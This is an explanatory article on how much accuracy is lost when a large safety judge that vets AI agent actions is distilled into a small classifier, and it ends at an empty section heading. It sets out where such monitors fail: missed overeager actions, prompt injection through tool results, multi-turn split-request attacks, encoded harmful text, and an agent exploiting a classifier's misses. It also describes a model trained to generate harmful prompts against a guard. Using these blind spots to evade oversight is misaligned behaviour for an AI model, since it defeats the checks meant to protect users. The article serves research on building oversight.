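# What accuracy is lost when a large safety judge is distilled into a small classifier

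## How a judge's verdicts become a small classifier's costs

A safety judge is a large language model that takes a set of written rules and an action that an AI agent has taken or proposes to take, and returns a verdict on whether the action is safe or unsafe under those rules. Developers use these verdicts to stop actions in live products, and can also use them during training to penalise actions that break a rule. Training requires so many verdicts that getting them all from a large model would be expensive, so a developer may collect a batch of them, train a much smaller classifier to reproduce them, and use the classifier to assign penalties from then on. This process is called knowledge distillation. Papers on it usually call the large model the teacher and the small one the student, but "judge" is a plainer word for a large model that gives safety verdicts.

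A student classifier rarely reproduces its judge's verdicts exactly, and an agent trained against the student also learns from the student's mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost and on which actions.

### What the judge reads and returns

Suppose an agent that manages files must not delete anything outside the workspace, which is the project folder the user opened, unless the user asked for it in this session. At the start of the session, the user says that the disk is full and that the old build logs in a system folder can be deleted. Twenty steps later, the agent proposes a command that deletes those logs. The folder is outside the workspace, but the rule permits the command because the user asked for the deletion. A judge with the rule, the session history and the proposed command can return "safe", add a sentence about the user's opening message, and attach a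 probability of, say, 4% that the action is a violation. If the command named the user's photo archive instead, the same judge should return "unsafe".

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this input formally. At step $t$, the model receives the user's request, the specifications of the available tools, the history of earlier actions and their results, and the candidate action. It returns a safe-or-unsafe verdict, whether the context contains a source of risk, the type of risk and, optionally, which step was unsafe. Risk and verdict are separate outputs because a context can contain a danger that the agent handles correctly. Similarly, in the file example, a path outside the workspace is a reason to look closer, but the user's request determines whether the action is safe.

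The rule can also be an input. The judge models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take a policy and a piece of content and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it, so a developer can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working judge of agent actions, a model that must approve a coding agent's riskier commands before they run. It checks each action against rules for blocking, then exceptions, then what the user authorised. In a case from the company's incident log that resembles the file example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete the branches on the remote server that matched a pattern. The judge should block this, since the user may have meant only the local copies.

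### Why training needs a cost at every step

The usual way to train an agent under such a rule is to give it two running scores, a reward for getting the task done and a cost for breaking the rule. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ (the agent's way of choosing actions) that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

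Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the cost, and $\gamma$ is a factor at or just below 1 that, when below 1, gives later steps slightly less weight. The cost budget $d$ is the limit on expected total cost. If every forbidden deletion costs 1, everything else costs 0, and $\gamma$ is 1, a budget of 0.1 allows an average of one forbidden deletion every ten episodes.

The formula allows a developer to assign the whole cost at the end of the episode, but this makes learning harder. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) points out that a label on a whole run shows whether a violation occurred, but not when it occurred or which action caused it. If the run was still acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, the first violation occurred between steps 21 and 40. A file agent that made one bad deletion among forty ordinary steps would need many such runs to learn which step caused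 the violation, whereas a dense cost, computed at every step, would identify the deletion directly.

A cost can also be assigned to the right step but come too late to serve as a warning. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes driving simulators in which the cost stays at zero until the car hits something, so it gives no direct indication of danger while the car is heading for a barrier. The learning algorithm can attribute some of the cost to earlier steps, but only after a collision. A judge that reads a proposed deletion before it runs has an easier task because the violation is visible in the command.

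Some developers have the judge assess whole runs instead of individual steps. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a language-model judge to compare whole runs of a tool-using agent. The judge can see the agent's thinking, so it has plenty of context, and this approach needs far fewer calls than judging each step. Low and colleagues also use whole-run labels, but train a small estimator to work out which steps are to blame. It represents the probability that a run has not yet broken the rule as a product of one factor per step. A factor near 1 means the step adds little evidence of a violation, while a factor far below 1 means the step is a likely cause. The estimator assigns little blame to a step that also appears often in acceptable runs. This could be a problem for the file agent, because a forbidden deletion looks just like a permitted one unless the estimator's summary of the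 history retains the user's request.

Calling the judge at each step avoids that guesswork but takes time. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed several guard models, which are trained specifically to label text or actions safe or unsafe. One with 8 billion parameters that writes out its reasons before the verdict took 792 milliseconds per input. Their own model of the same size, which replaces the written reasons with a few internal states, took 57 milliseconds. Most of Tetteh and Fleming's training runs last a million steps. At those speeds, judging every step in sequence would take about nine days with written reasons and about sixteen hours without them.

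Whether that is too much depends on the agent. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports 1.57 seconds per step for a guard that gives reasons and 0.15 seconds for one that returns only a verdict. The agent itself takes 3.75 seconds per step, so the reasoning guard adds about 42% to the running time, which is a nuisance but hardly prohibitive. With a small agent in a fast simulator, the judge would take nearly all the time. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) measured a case in between. They trained a model to write prompts that provoke harmful answers, using a guard model's score as the reward. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter guard with a 435-million-parameter student cut training time from 17 hours 23 minutes to 9 hours 8 minutes. The student takes only a quarter of the guard's time per token, so much of the remaining time presumably went to the other models in the loop.

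A system can keep the judge but run it less often. Tetteh and Fleming query their scoring model on every fourth step in some environments and reuse the last score in between, but a file agent on that schedule could delete a folder between two queries. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) uses the evaluator only on runs that look new. OpenAI screens content with small classifiers and sends only the relevant part to its reasoning judge, yet safety reasoning has still taken as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches. Distillation goes further, because the judge need not run at all once the student is trained.

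### The distillation loss

To build the student, a developer runs the judge over a large set of recorded steps and stores its answers. For step $i$, let $p_i$ be the judge's probability that the action is unsafe, the soft label. Let $c_i$ be the yes-or-no verdict, the hard label, with 1 for unsafe, and let $q_i$ be the student's probability. Training adjusts the student to make this quantity small:

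$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)+\alpha\,H(c_i,q_i)\Big]$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},\qquad H(c,q)=-c\ln q-(1-c)\ln(1-q)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student's probability equals the judge's and grows as the two move further apart. The second, the cross-entropy, is small when the student puts high probability on the hard label. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each term counts.

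Suppose the judge gives the deletion of the photo archive a 90% chance of being a violation and the student gives it 60%. The divergence is about 0.23 and the cross-entropy about 0.51, so with $\alpha=0.5$ the loss on this step is about 0.37. If the student moves to 90%, the divergence falls to zero, but the cross-entropy stays positive and keeps falling as the student moves closer to 100%. The loss on a single step is smallest at $q=(1-\alpha)p+\alpha c$, which is 95% here. Training with both terms therefore pushes the student to be more confident than the judge, which affects whether its scores can be read as probabilities.

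Lee and colleagues use this loss with equal weights. For the examples they generated, $c_i$ is the judge's own probability thresholded at 0.5. For the rest, $c_i$ comes from the labels of an existing dataset, so the two terms can have conflicting targets. If the judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 1 and the dataset label is "safe", the loss is lowest when the student predicts 0.5, which is the threshold between the two verdicts.

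Many judges return a verdict in words, without a score. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), two judges write a safety analysis and then output "safe" or "unsafe", and a parser handles answers that fit neither. With such a judge, $p_i$ can only be 0 or 1, so the divergence reduces to the cross-entropy on the verdict, and the whole loss becomes ordinary training on labels. The labels omit the judge's uncertainty, so a borderline deletion and a clearly unsafe one can both reach the student as "unsafe". A developer can recover some of this information by asking the judge several times and using the share of "unsafe" answers as a score, but this costs several times as much.

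It is unclear how much the judge's doubt helps the student. The standard method, described in detail in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), exaggerates that doubt by dividing the models' raw scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 4, a judge's 99% becomes about 76%. Lee and colleagues tried several temperatures and got their best results at zero, which is equivalent to using hard labels, so they used hard labels throughout. This result comes from one judge and one dataset, but it suggests that a judge without probabilities need not produce a worse student.

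### What the copy leaves out

Distilling a judge into a small classifier reduces the number of parameters, as when Lee and colleagues went from 8 billion to 435 million. Developers often remove other things at the same time, including information from the input, and can easily blame the smaller model for errors caused by that missing information.

Written reasoning is the obvious thing to remove, since it accounts for most of the judge's delay. Without it, the small classifier has to go from the input to the answer in a single pass, whereas the judge wrote a few hundred words first.

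Distillation usually drops the text of the rule as well. OpenAI notes that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. The file agent's student would be trained on thousands of deletions with their verdicts and would have to learn from them that the user's request matters. If the developer later permits deletions in the system's temporary folder, the judge applies the new rule at once, while the student follows the old one until someone relabels the data and retrains it. But if the rule stays fixed, the missing text need not reduce accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models.

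The amount of history in the input also matters. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* tests one of its judges on the current step alone and on the current step plus at most two earlier ones. Neither input would include what the user said about the build logs twenty steps earlier. Without that remark, the permitted deletion and a forbidden one are the same input, so no amount of training can teach a classifier to tell them apart.

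A shorter input can still help. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its judge reads, so that the agent's arguments cannot influence the verdict. It also removes the results of tool calls, which can contain instructions planted by outsiders. Restoring both lowered the judge's performance on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions. A version that read only the tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. If a rule has an exception about the user's wishes, the user's messages are the one part of the history that cannot be removed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company later restored a little context, and the judge now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

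### Two gaps

Comparing a student's verdicts with the judge's shows how closely the student copies the judge. Finding out how accurate the judge is requires gold labels, which are made independently of it. Stanton and colleagues draw this distinction for distillation in general. They call the match between student and teacher "fidelity" and the student's performance on new data "generalization", and they observe that a student can outperform its teacher only by differing from it.

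A classifier that copied its judge perfectly would also copy the judge's mistakes. Anthropic's judge let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the judge had recognised the danger but treated something the user said as consent to an action it did not cover. The judge in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* favoured whichever run came first in the prompt in about 60% of comparisons during one training run. Random ordering keeps this preference from biasing training on average, but the preference still adds noise to the verdicts.

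Four steps from the file agent show how the two gaps combine. The verdicts are invented to be consistent with a student that has learned to flag any visible deletion outside the workspace.

| Step | Gold label | Judge | Student | Effect of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deletes the photo archive, which the user never mentioned | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | none |
| 2. Deletes the build logs, as the user asked | safe | safe | unsafe | adds a false alarm |
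| 3. Deletes a shared folder after the user said "tidy up the project" | unsafe | safe | unsafe | cancels the judge's miss |
| 4. Runs an older script that deletes backups outside the workspace | unsafe | safe | safe | passes on the judge's miss |

Judge and student each get two steps out of four right, yet they give the same verdict on only two. Steps 2 and 3 are flips, inputs on which the student departs from the judge. With only two possible verdicts, a flip always turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one, so the student's error rate is

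$$e_{\text{student}}=e_{\text{judge}}+f_{\text{right}}-f_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $f_{\text{right}}$ is the share of steps on which the student flips a correct verdict and $f_{\text{wrong}}$ the share on which it flips an incorrect one. Here that is $\tfrac{2}{4}+\tfrac{1}{4}-\tfrac{1}{4}=\tfrac{2}{4}$. The cancellation in step 3 is luck of a sort. The student ignores what the user said, which happens to help where the judge read too much into it and hurts where the judge read it correctly.

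### Scoring the verdicts

An error rate counts a false alarm and a missed deletion equally, so evaluations report the two kinds of error separately. Recall is the share of truly hazardous steps that a classifier flags. In the table, the judge flags one of three and the student flags two. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless steps that a classifier flags. The student flags the table's only harmless step, and the judge does not. Both rates depend on which labels are treated as correct. If a developer has no gold labels and scores the student against the judge, the student's correct flag on step 3 counts as a false alarm.

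Precision is the share of flagged steps that are hazardous, and it rises as hazards become more common. Anthropic's full system has a recall of 83% on its 52 real cases and a false-positive rate of 0.4% on ordinary traffic. At those rates, if ten of 10,000 steps were hazardous, the system would catch about eight and raise about forty false alarms, for a precision of about 17%. If 1,000 of the steps were hazardous, its precision would be about 96%.

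The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are. In the table, the judge's F1 is 0.50 and the student's is 0.67.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, the probability above which the classifier labels a step unsafe. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also flags more harmless steps. Anthropic's system makes a similar tradeoff through instructions instead of a numeric threshold. Its fast first stage, which is instructed to block when in doubt, misses 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and blocks 8.5% of ordinary ones. A second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged, which lowers the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%.

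To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and take the area under the curve. A classifier that ranks every hazardous step above every harmless one gets an area of 1, while random scores give roughly the share of hazardous steps in the data. This area can differ greatly from F1. On one benchmark, Lee and colleagues report an F1 of 0.03 for a small older classifier whose area under the curve is 0.70, presumably because most of its scores for harmful text fell below the threshold. The area can't be computed for a classifier that doesn't output scores, so they leave the entry blank for one guard model whose software gives no probability.

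In training, a developer can set the cost $c_t$ to 1 for each step on which the student's score exceeds the threshold and to 0 otherwise, or can use the score itself as $c_t$. A deletion scored at 0.49 adds no cost under a threshold of 0.5. If raw scores are used, every step adds some cost, and a hundred harmless steps scored at 0.01 each use as much of the budget as one violation scored at 1.

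## The case that little accuracy is lost

Researchers who distill a large safety judge into a small classifier often report losing little accuracy, and some report losing none. Their classifiers have between a tenth and a thousandth of the judge's parameters, yet they score close to the judge against gold labels and occasionally above it. If these results are right, most of the errors an agent encounters in training come from the judge, and a developer who wants fewer of them should work on the judge or the rules before the classifier.

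One reason to expect little loss of accuracy is that a yes-or-no verdict on a request uses only a small part of a large language model's ability, which extends to writing code and translating poetry. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Encoders Suffice?* that safety classification is mainly a reading task. It should therefore suit encoders, which read a whole text at once and return a score, whereas a generative model writes its answer word by word.

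Omitting written reasoning may also sacrifice little accuracy. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compared guard models that write out their reasoning with guards trained on labels alone. The reasoning did not measurably improve accuracy in models of 1.24 and 3 billion parameters. It changed the initial verdict on only about 5% of inputs and cost about 100 times as much to run. An encoder with 395 million parameters, trained only on labels, matched the 1.24-billion-parameter reasoning guard. Both reasoning guards are small for safety judges, though, and a much larger model may benefit more from reasoning.

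In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard with 0.6 billion parameters did almost as well as the 4 and 8 billion parameter versions on kinds of input that were not in its training data. But the effect of size seems to depend on the policy. *BARRED* (2026) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on individual policies. The small models were about as accurate as the large ones on a simple policy about repetition, but the larger models did better on privacy and health policies.

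Some of the more striking figures in this literature do not measure the accuracy lost in distillation. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes a 149-million-parameter student that reaches 98.5% of the performance of WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model. But the student was not distilled from WildGuard, and it looks up similar labelled examples every time it runs. Guo and colleagues themselves say that compact models often struggle with patterns that depend on context.

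### A student that outscored its judge

Lee and colleagues offer a more direct comparison. Their judge was Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and their student was an encoder with 435 million. They trained the student on WildGuardMix, a public set of requests and responses labelled for harmfulness, and on 100,000 generated harmful requests with responses that the judge labelled. They scored both models on four public test sets.

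| Test set | Judge F1 | Student F1 | Judge area | Student area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806 | 0.724 | 0.887 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.482 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix, test part | 0.685 | 0.758 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.708 | 0.736 | 0.772 | 0.836 |

"Area" is the area under the precision-recall curve. On both averages, the student beats a judge eighteen times its size.

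The averages depend heavily on ToxicChat, where the judge does badly. Without that test set, the judge leads on F1 by 0.782 to 0.771, and the areas are nearly equal at 0.867 and 0.863. The student's lead on WildGuardMix is also hard to interpret, because the student's training data came from the same source. The judge has the higher F1 on the two remaining test sets.

The student also learned from WildGuardMix's own labels, and the results suggest that these pulled it away from its judge. WildGuard, a model fine-tuned on the same dataset, has F1 scores of 0.727, 0.655, 0.860 and 0.750 on the four test sets, in the order of the table. The student is within 0.03 of WildGuard on all four, but differs from its own judge by 0.07 or more on three. A student that beats its judge by learning from a second set of labels is a good classifier, but its scores are little evidence of how accurately a small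 model can copy a judge.

The largest loss, on OpenAI Moderation, may be easier to repair than it looks. F1 falls by 0.08 there, but the area under the curve falls by less than 0.01, so the student ranks the texts about as well as the judge does. Much of the F1 loss probably comes from where the threshold is set, and a developer with some gold labels from that source could move it. In a second set of judge scores, which Lee and colleagues give in an appendix, the judge's area on this test is 0.875, slightly below the student's. Given both sets of scores, it is safest to treat the two as equal at ranking these texts.

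Without the generated examples, the student averaged an F1 of 0.727. Adding them raised F1 by 0.008, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. The area under the curve rose from 0.796 to 0.836, which is well beyond that variation.

The student's size mattered in these experiments. A student with 184 million parameters averaged an F1 of 0.709, level with the judge, but one with 71 million scored 0.644. A generative student with 494 million parameters scored only 0.691, so the kind of model mattered too.

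Lee and colleagues also measured how harmful their attack-writing model's prompts became under each source of reward. The judge gave the finished prompts an average harmfulness rating of 0.99 when it supplied the reward itself, and 0.82 when the student did. Two older small classifiers gave the attack writer a reward of about 0.84 during training, but the judge rated the resulting prompts at 0.00. The student was clearly a much more reliable source of reward than these older classifiers. However, the attack writer was rewarded when the student flagged something, so the only student errors it could exploit were false alarms. An agent penalized for each flagged step would instead benefit from misses, which this experiment did not test.

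### A test on independent labels

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these complications. It also used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. The researchers corrected or dropped about 2% of the rows, those where they knew the judge was wrong or unreliable, and trained several students on the rest of its verdicts and the corrected ones. The students ranged from a formula that weighs word and character counts to a generative model with half a billion parameters.

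The held-out test set contains 6,361 prompts with gold labels that did not come from the judge. It has 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, and many of the harmless ones were chosen because they look suspicious. The judge caught 73.6% of the harmful prompts. The generative student caught 70.8%, and an encoder with 66 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the judge's size, caught 77.1%.

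Recall alone makes the encoder look better than it is, because the encoder raised false alarms on 10.3% of the harmless prompts (95% interval 8.0–12.8%), compared with 4.8% (3.2–6.5%) for the judge and 3.8% (2.3–5.3%) for the generative student. The encoder's higher rate is very likely a real difference, while the generative student's advantage over the judge amounts to six prompts and could be chance. Averaging the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts passed gives 0.844 for the judge and about 0.834 for each student. The view that little accuracy is lost holds up well on that measure, since both students are about one point worse than the judge, though their errors are distributed differently.

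The distribution of inputs matters a lot when hazards are rare. At these rates, if a file agent took 10,000 steps, ten of them hazardous, the judge would give about 480 false penalties and the encoder about 1,030, while catching seven or eight of the hazards. Ordinary steps would look less suspicious than these test prompts, so both should give fewer false penalties in practice, but the encoder could still penalize a lot of harmless work.

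Meta's own small version of Llama Guard 3 has the same weakness. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter student on the outputs of the 8-billion-parameter judge. On English text, the student's F1 is slightly lower than the judge's (0.904 against 0.939), but its false-positive rate is more than double (8.4% against 4.0%). In German, F1 falls only from 0.877 to 0.847, while the false-positive rate rises from 3.2% to 13.5%. Fedorov and colleagues also pruned the student and stored its weights at low precision, but this is probably not the main cause of the English loss, since a larger version that skipped those steps scored about the same, with an F1 of 0.899 and a false-positive rate of 9.0%. Distillation added 1.3 points of F1 over ordinary fine-tuning.

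### Where the students fall behind

A verdict can also include the kind of harm, and the gap is wider on that label. da Cruz Filho and colleagues grouped hazards into seven categories and scored each one on 1,176 prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. These prompts are the most balanced part of their test data.

| Category | Gold prompts | Judge F1 | Generative student F1 | Encoder F1 |
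|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |
| Unweighted mean | 1,176 | 0.556 | 0.503 | 0.500 |
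| 95% interval of the mean | | 0.524–0.586 | 0.472–0.535 | 0.468–0.529 |

The judge's lead of 0.056 over the encoder is probably real, even though the intervals overlap slightly, because it is about two and a half times the standard error they imply. On 3,000 prompts with adversarial phrasing, the encoder scores higher, with a mean of 0.618 against the judge's 0.588. That difference is small enough to be chance, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues claim only that the encoder matches the judge on these prompts.

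The word-count baseline scores 0.529 on the balanced prompts, higher than either student in the table, but it also flags 25.2% of the harmless prompts. All of the balanced prompts are harmful, so a classifier that flags too many prompts loses little there as long as it picks the right category. The means are therefore a poor guide to how well a student would separate permitted from forbidden steps.

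A student can also lose accuracy after distillation. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues stored the generative student's weights in 8 bits so that it would run quickly on an ordinary processor, its mean on the balanced prompts fell from 0.503 to 0.467. That drop is about two-thirds as large as the student's original gap to the judge.

### Whether the categories are to blame

da Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that the categories limit everyone's accuracy more than model size does. Their main example is harmful advice. On the full test set, recall in this category is only about 14%, for the judge as well as for small students. The models usually call such prompts safe, because the advice sounds harmless on its own, or file them under illicit acts, because they notice the act that the advice concerns. If a network with 4 million parameters and a judge with 8 billion fail in the same way, the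 simplest explanation is that the category is badly drawn.

A narrower definition does seem to help. The category covers a hazard from the public benchmark (bad medical, legal or financial advice) and other harms that come in the form of advice. On the balanced prompts, which presumably contain only the benchmark hazard, the judge's F1 is about twice what it is on the full test set.

However, the shared failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students were trained on the judge's labels. If the judge rarely labels a prompt as harmful advice, students of any size have few examples to learn from, even if the definition is clear. Apart from the judge, the only model in the comparison that did not learn from these labels is the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which comes from the same family as the judge. A fairer test would train students of several sizes on gold labels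 for harmful advice and see whether they still failed.

The definitions could plausibly explain why every model scores low, but because the models share them, they can't explain why some students do worse than others or than the judge. On harmful advice, the encoder's F1 drops to 0.309 from the judge's 0.416, and a smaller encoder, with 22 million parameters, scores 0.294, while the generative student does about as well as the judge. With only 76 prompts, a recall of around 30% has a standard error of about five points, so the drop could be partly chance. But both encoders also lose at least 0.07 on physical harm and 0.08 on sexual content, the categories the judge handles best.

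Self-harm is a category where the training recipe clearly matters. It has about 1,300 rows in the training corpus, fewer than any other kind of harm, while about 68% of the corpus is safe. A student can get a low average loss on such data by almost never predicting self-harm. To prevent this, da Cruz Filho and colleagues multiply the loss on each category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negatives to positives, up to a limit of 12. For self-harm this is roughly

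$$\sqrt{\frac{95{,}700}{1{,}300}}\approx 8.6,$$

so missing one self-harm prompt costs the student between eight and nine times as much as it would without the weight.

Removing the weighting from the training loss of a small network with about 4 million parameters cut its F1 on self-harm from 0.573 to 0.196 and its recall on all harmful prompts from 48.7% to 26.0%. False alarms also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, because the network flagged less of everything. The experiment used one training run per setting, and the same kind of network scored 0.451 in the main comparison but 0.422 as the starting point here, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The drop of 0.377 in self-harm F1 is far larger than that. This result is encouraging for the optimistic view because a simple change to the loss recovers most of the lost accuracy, although it also inflates the student's reported probabilities.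 A developer who skips the weighting could lose far more accuracy than the published comparisons suggest.

### The judge as a ceiling

Every student in this recipe learns to reproduce the judge's verdicts, so da Cruz Filho and colleagues call the judge "a ceiling". The judge missed 1,520 of the 5,761 harmful prompts, and the generative student missed 1,683. If the student missed every prompt that the judge missed, about 90% of its misses came from the judge, and distillation added only 163.

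The totals do not establish this, because they show only the net effect of the student's flips. The published recall would be the same if the student made 163 new misses and corrected none of the teacher's, or made 500 and corrected 337. Distinguishing these cases requires both models' verdicts on each prompt, which da Cruz Filho and colleagues do not report.

The judge's accuracy is not an absolute ceiling for the student. The encoder missed 1,319 harmful prompts, so it must have caught at least 201 that the judge let through. It probably did this partly by flagging more readily, since it also raised more false alarms. A student can also beat its judge without any outside labels, by averaging out the judge's random mistakes. Suppose a judge calls a permitted deletion unsafe in one case out of ten, with no pattern to the mistakes. A student trained on thousands of similar deletions will mostly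 see the label "safe" and may learn to answer correctly every time. But if the judge always treats "tidy up the project" as permission to delete a shared folder, the student sees no counterexamples and learns the same mistake.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* found that a small encoder stayed accurate when the researchers added errors to its training labels, which suggests that a student can be accurate despite some errors in the judge's labels. It may still share the judge's blind spots. Lee and colleagues found that neither Llama Guard 3 nor their student could reliably detect harmful text that was encoded to hide its words, and both had areas under the curve below 0.5. The student may have inherited this weakness, or both models may have lacked examples. After further training that included 25 encoded examples, the student's area rose above 0.9, while the judge still had trouble.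 A developer who knows about a blind spot may therefore be able to repair it more easily in the student than in the judge.

### Encoders against a panel of judges

Training on several judges is another way to avoid one judge's blind spots. Jeon and colleagues labeled about 563,000 pairs of prompts and responses by majority vote of seven judges, including Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4. They trained encoders of 150 million and 400 million parameters on these labels, then tested them on 42,899 responses to prompts from two benchmarks held out of training. Four models wrote the test responses. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written responses for the training set, so mainly the prompts were new to the encoders.

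The smaller encoder reached an F1 of 0.547, ahead of four of the seven judges: Llama Guard 4 (0.385), Llama Guard 3 (0.309) and two prompted language models (0.319 and 0.289). The other three judges scored 0.615, 0.706 and 0.767. The highest-scoring judge follows the official protocol of a benchmark that supplied most of the test prompts, which may have given it an advantage. Jeon and colleagues do not report how the majority vote itself scores on this test, so the results show how the encoders compare with individual judges but not how much accuracy they lost in copying the panel.

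The test covered a plain request in a single message and three kinds of multi-turn attack, which reframe the request, escalate gradually, or split the request into parts that look harmless. The share of harmful responses that each model missed varied a lot. The third row shows the judge with the second-highest F1, which uses the method of the SorryBench benchmark.

| Model | Single message | Reframed | Escalated | Split into parts | All |
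|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 150 million | 30.5% | 39.3% | 33.2% | 50.6% | 42.2% |
| Encoder, 400 million | 13.2% | 18.3% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 14.6% |
| SorryBench judge | 9.3% | 8.1% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.8% | 63.2% | 74.8% | 67.1% | 65.8% |

Jeon and colleagues attribute the smaller encoder's trouble with split requests to its input, which contains only the last exchange. The harmful purpose may be visible only in earlier turns. But the larger encoder gets the same input and misses just 11.6% of these cases, so the missing turns cannot be the whole explanation.

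The larger encoder has a low miss rate but raises many false alarms. It flags 13.4% of all responses, compared with 4.8% for the smaller one, and its F1 is only 0.449. Its false-positive rate, inferred from the published figures, is about 10%, compared with about 3% for the SorryBench judge, which also catches slightly more of the harmful responses. The larger encoder is also no better at ranking overall. It has a 92.9% chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one, compared with 93.9% for the smaller encoder. Much of the difference between the two encoders therefore probably comes from their thresholds.

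There is also some doubt about what the gold labels mean. Jeon and colleagues say that the labels describe the original prompts and that nobody labelled the responses separately. Of the 1,400 source prompts, 1,200 come from AILuminate, whose public prompts da Cruz Filho and colleagues describe as harmful by construction. That is hard to reconcile with the published scores, which imply that only about 5% of the responses count as harmful. The comparison between models may still be informative, but the absolute scores deserve little weight.

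The encoders score much higher on responses where the judges agree. Jeon and colleagues made a second version of the data that kept a response only if no judge called it harmful or at least five of the seven did, which removed 45% of the training rows. On test responses filtered for strong agreement, the smaller encoder's F1 rose from 0.547 to 0.800 and the larger one's from 0.449 to 0.851. They conclude that noisy labels limit the encoders more than architecture does. Training on the filtered data supports this conclusion, because it raised the scores on the same test responses further, to 0.853 and 0.900.

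But filtering by agreement removes difficult cases along with careless labels. Judges are likely to split over a response when the rule is vague or the harm depends on context, and a small classifier may well struggle with the same responses. A deletion that follows the instruction "tidy up the project" could easily get three votes out of seven, and filtering would then remove it from both the training set and the test set.

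## The case that the loss falls on rare and hard inputs

Other researchers accept that a small classifier reproduces most of a large model's verdicts, but argue that its errors are concentrated in kinds of harm with few training examples and in inputs that are hard to read correctly. If so, the classifier could score within a point of its judge on average and still be unreliable on the steps where the developer most needed a judge.

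Rarity and difficulty are separate properties. The file agent could destroy files outside the workspace without issuing a delete command by shortening a backup's retention period so that the old copies expire overnight. If ten of 10,000 training steps look like this, the hazard is rare, whether or not a small model would find it difficult. Deletions whose safety depends on what the user said twenty steps earlier may be common and still hard to classify.

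### Why an average neglects rare cases

The distillation loss is an average over training steps. If the steps fall into groups, such as ordinary edits, plain deletions and changes to backup settings, the loss can be written as

$$L=\sum_{g}\pi_g L_g ,$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of steps in group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss within that group. For the backup changes, $\pi_g$ is 0.001. Suppose the judge labels them all "unsafe" and the student gives each a 14% chance of being a violation. The cross-entropy is about 1.97 per step, which adds only 0.002 to $L$. Cutting the loss on each of the other 9,990 steps by 0.002 would improve the average just as much as learning the rare hazard perfectly. If a small network has room for only one of these improvements, the loss gives it no reason to prefer the rare hazard.

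Common cases also use less of a network's capacity than their number suggests. Thousands of plain deletions share words and structure, so one learned pattern covers most of them. An unusual case shares little with the others, so a network may have to memorize it almost individually. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, suggest that large image classifiers use most of their capacity for such rare examples, which would explain why smaller networks lose accuracy on them first. They infer this from the images that smaller networks get wrong and don't directly measure what the extra capacity does.

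A student of any size can also inherit its judge's consistent mistakes, and a rare hazard offers few correct labels to outweigh them.

### Two guard models with different errors

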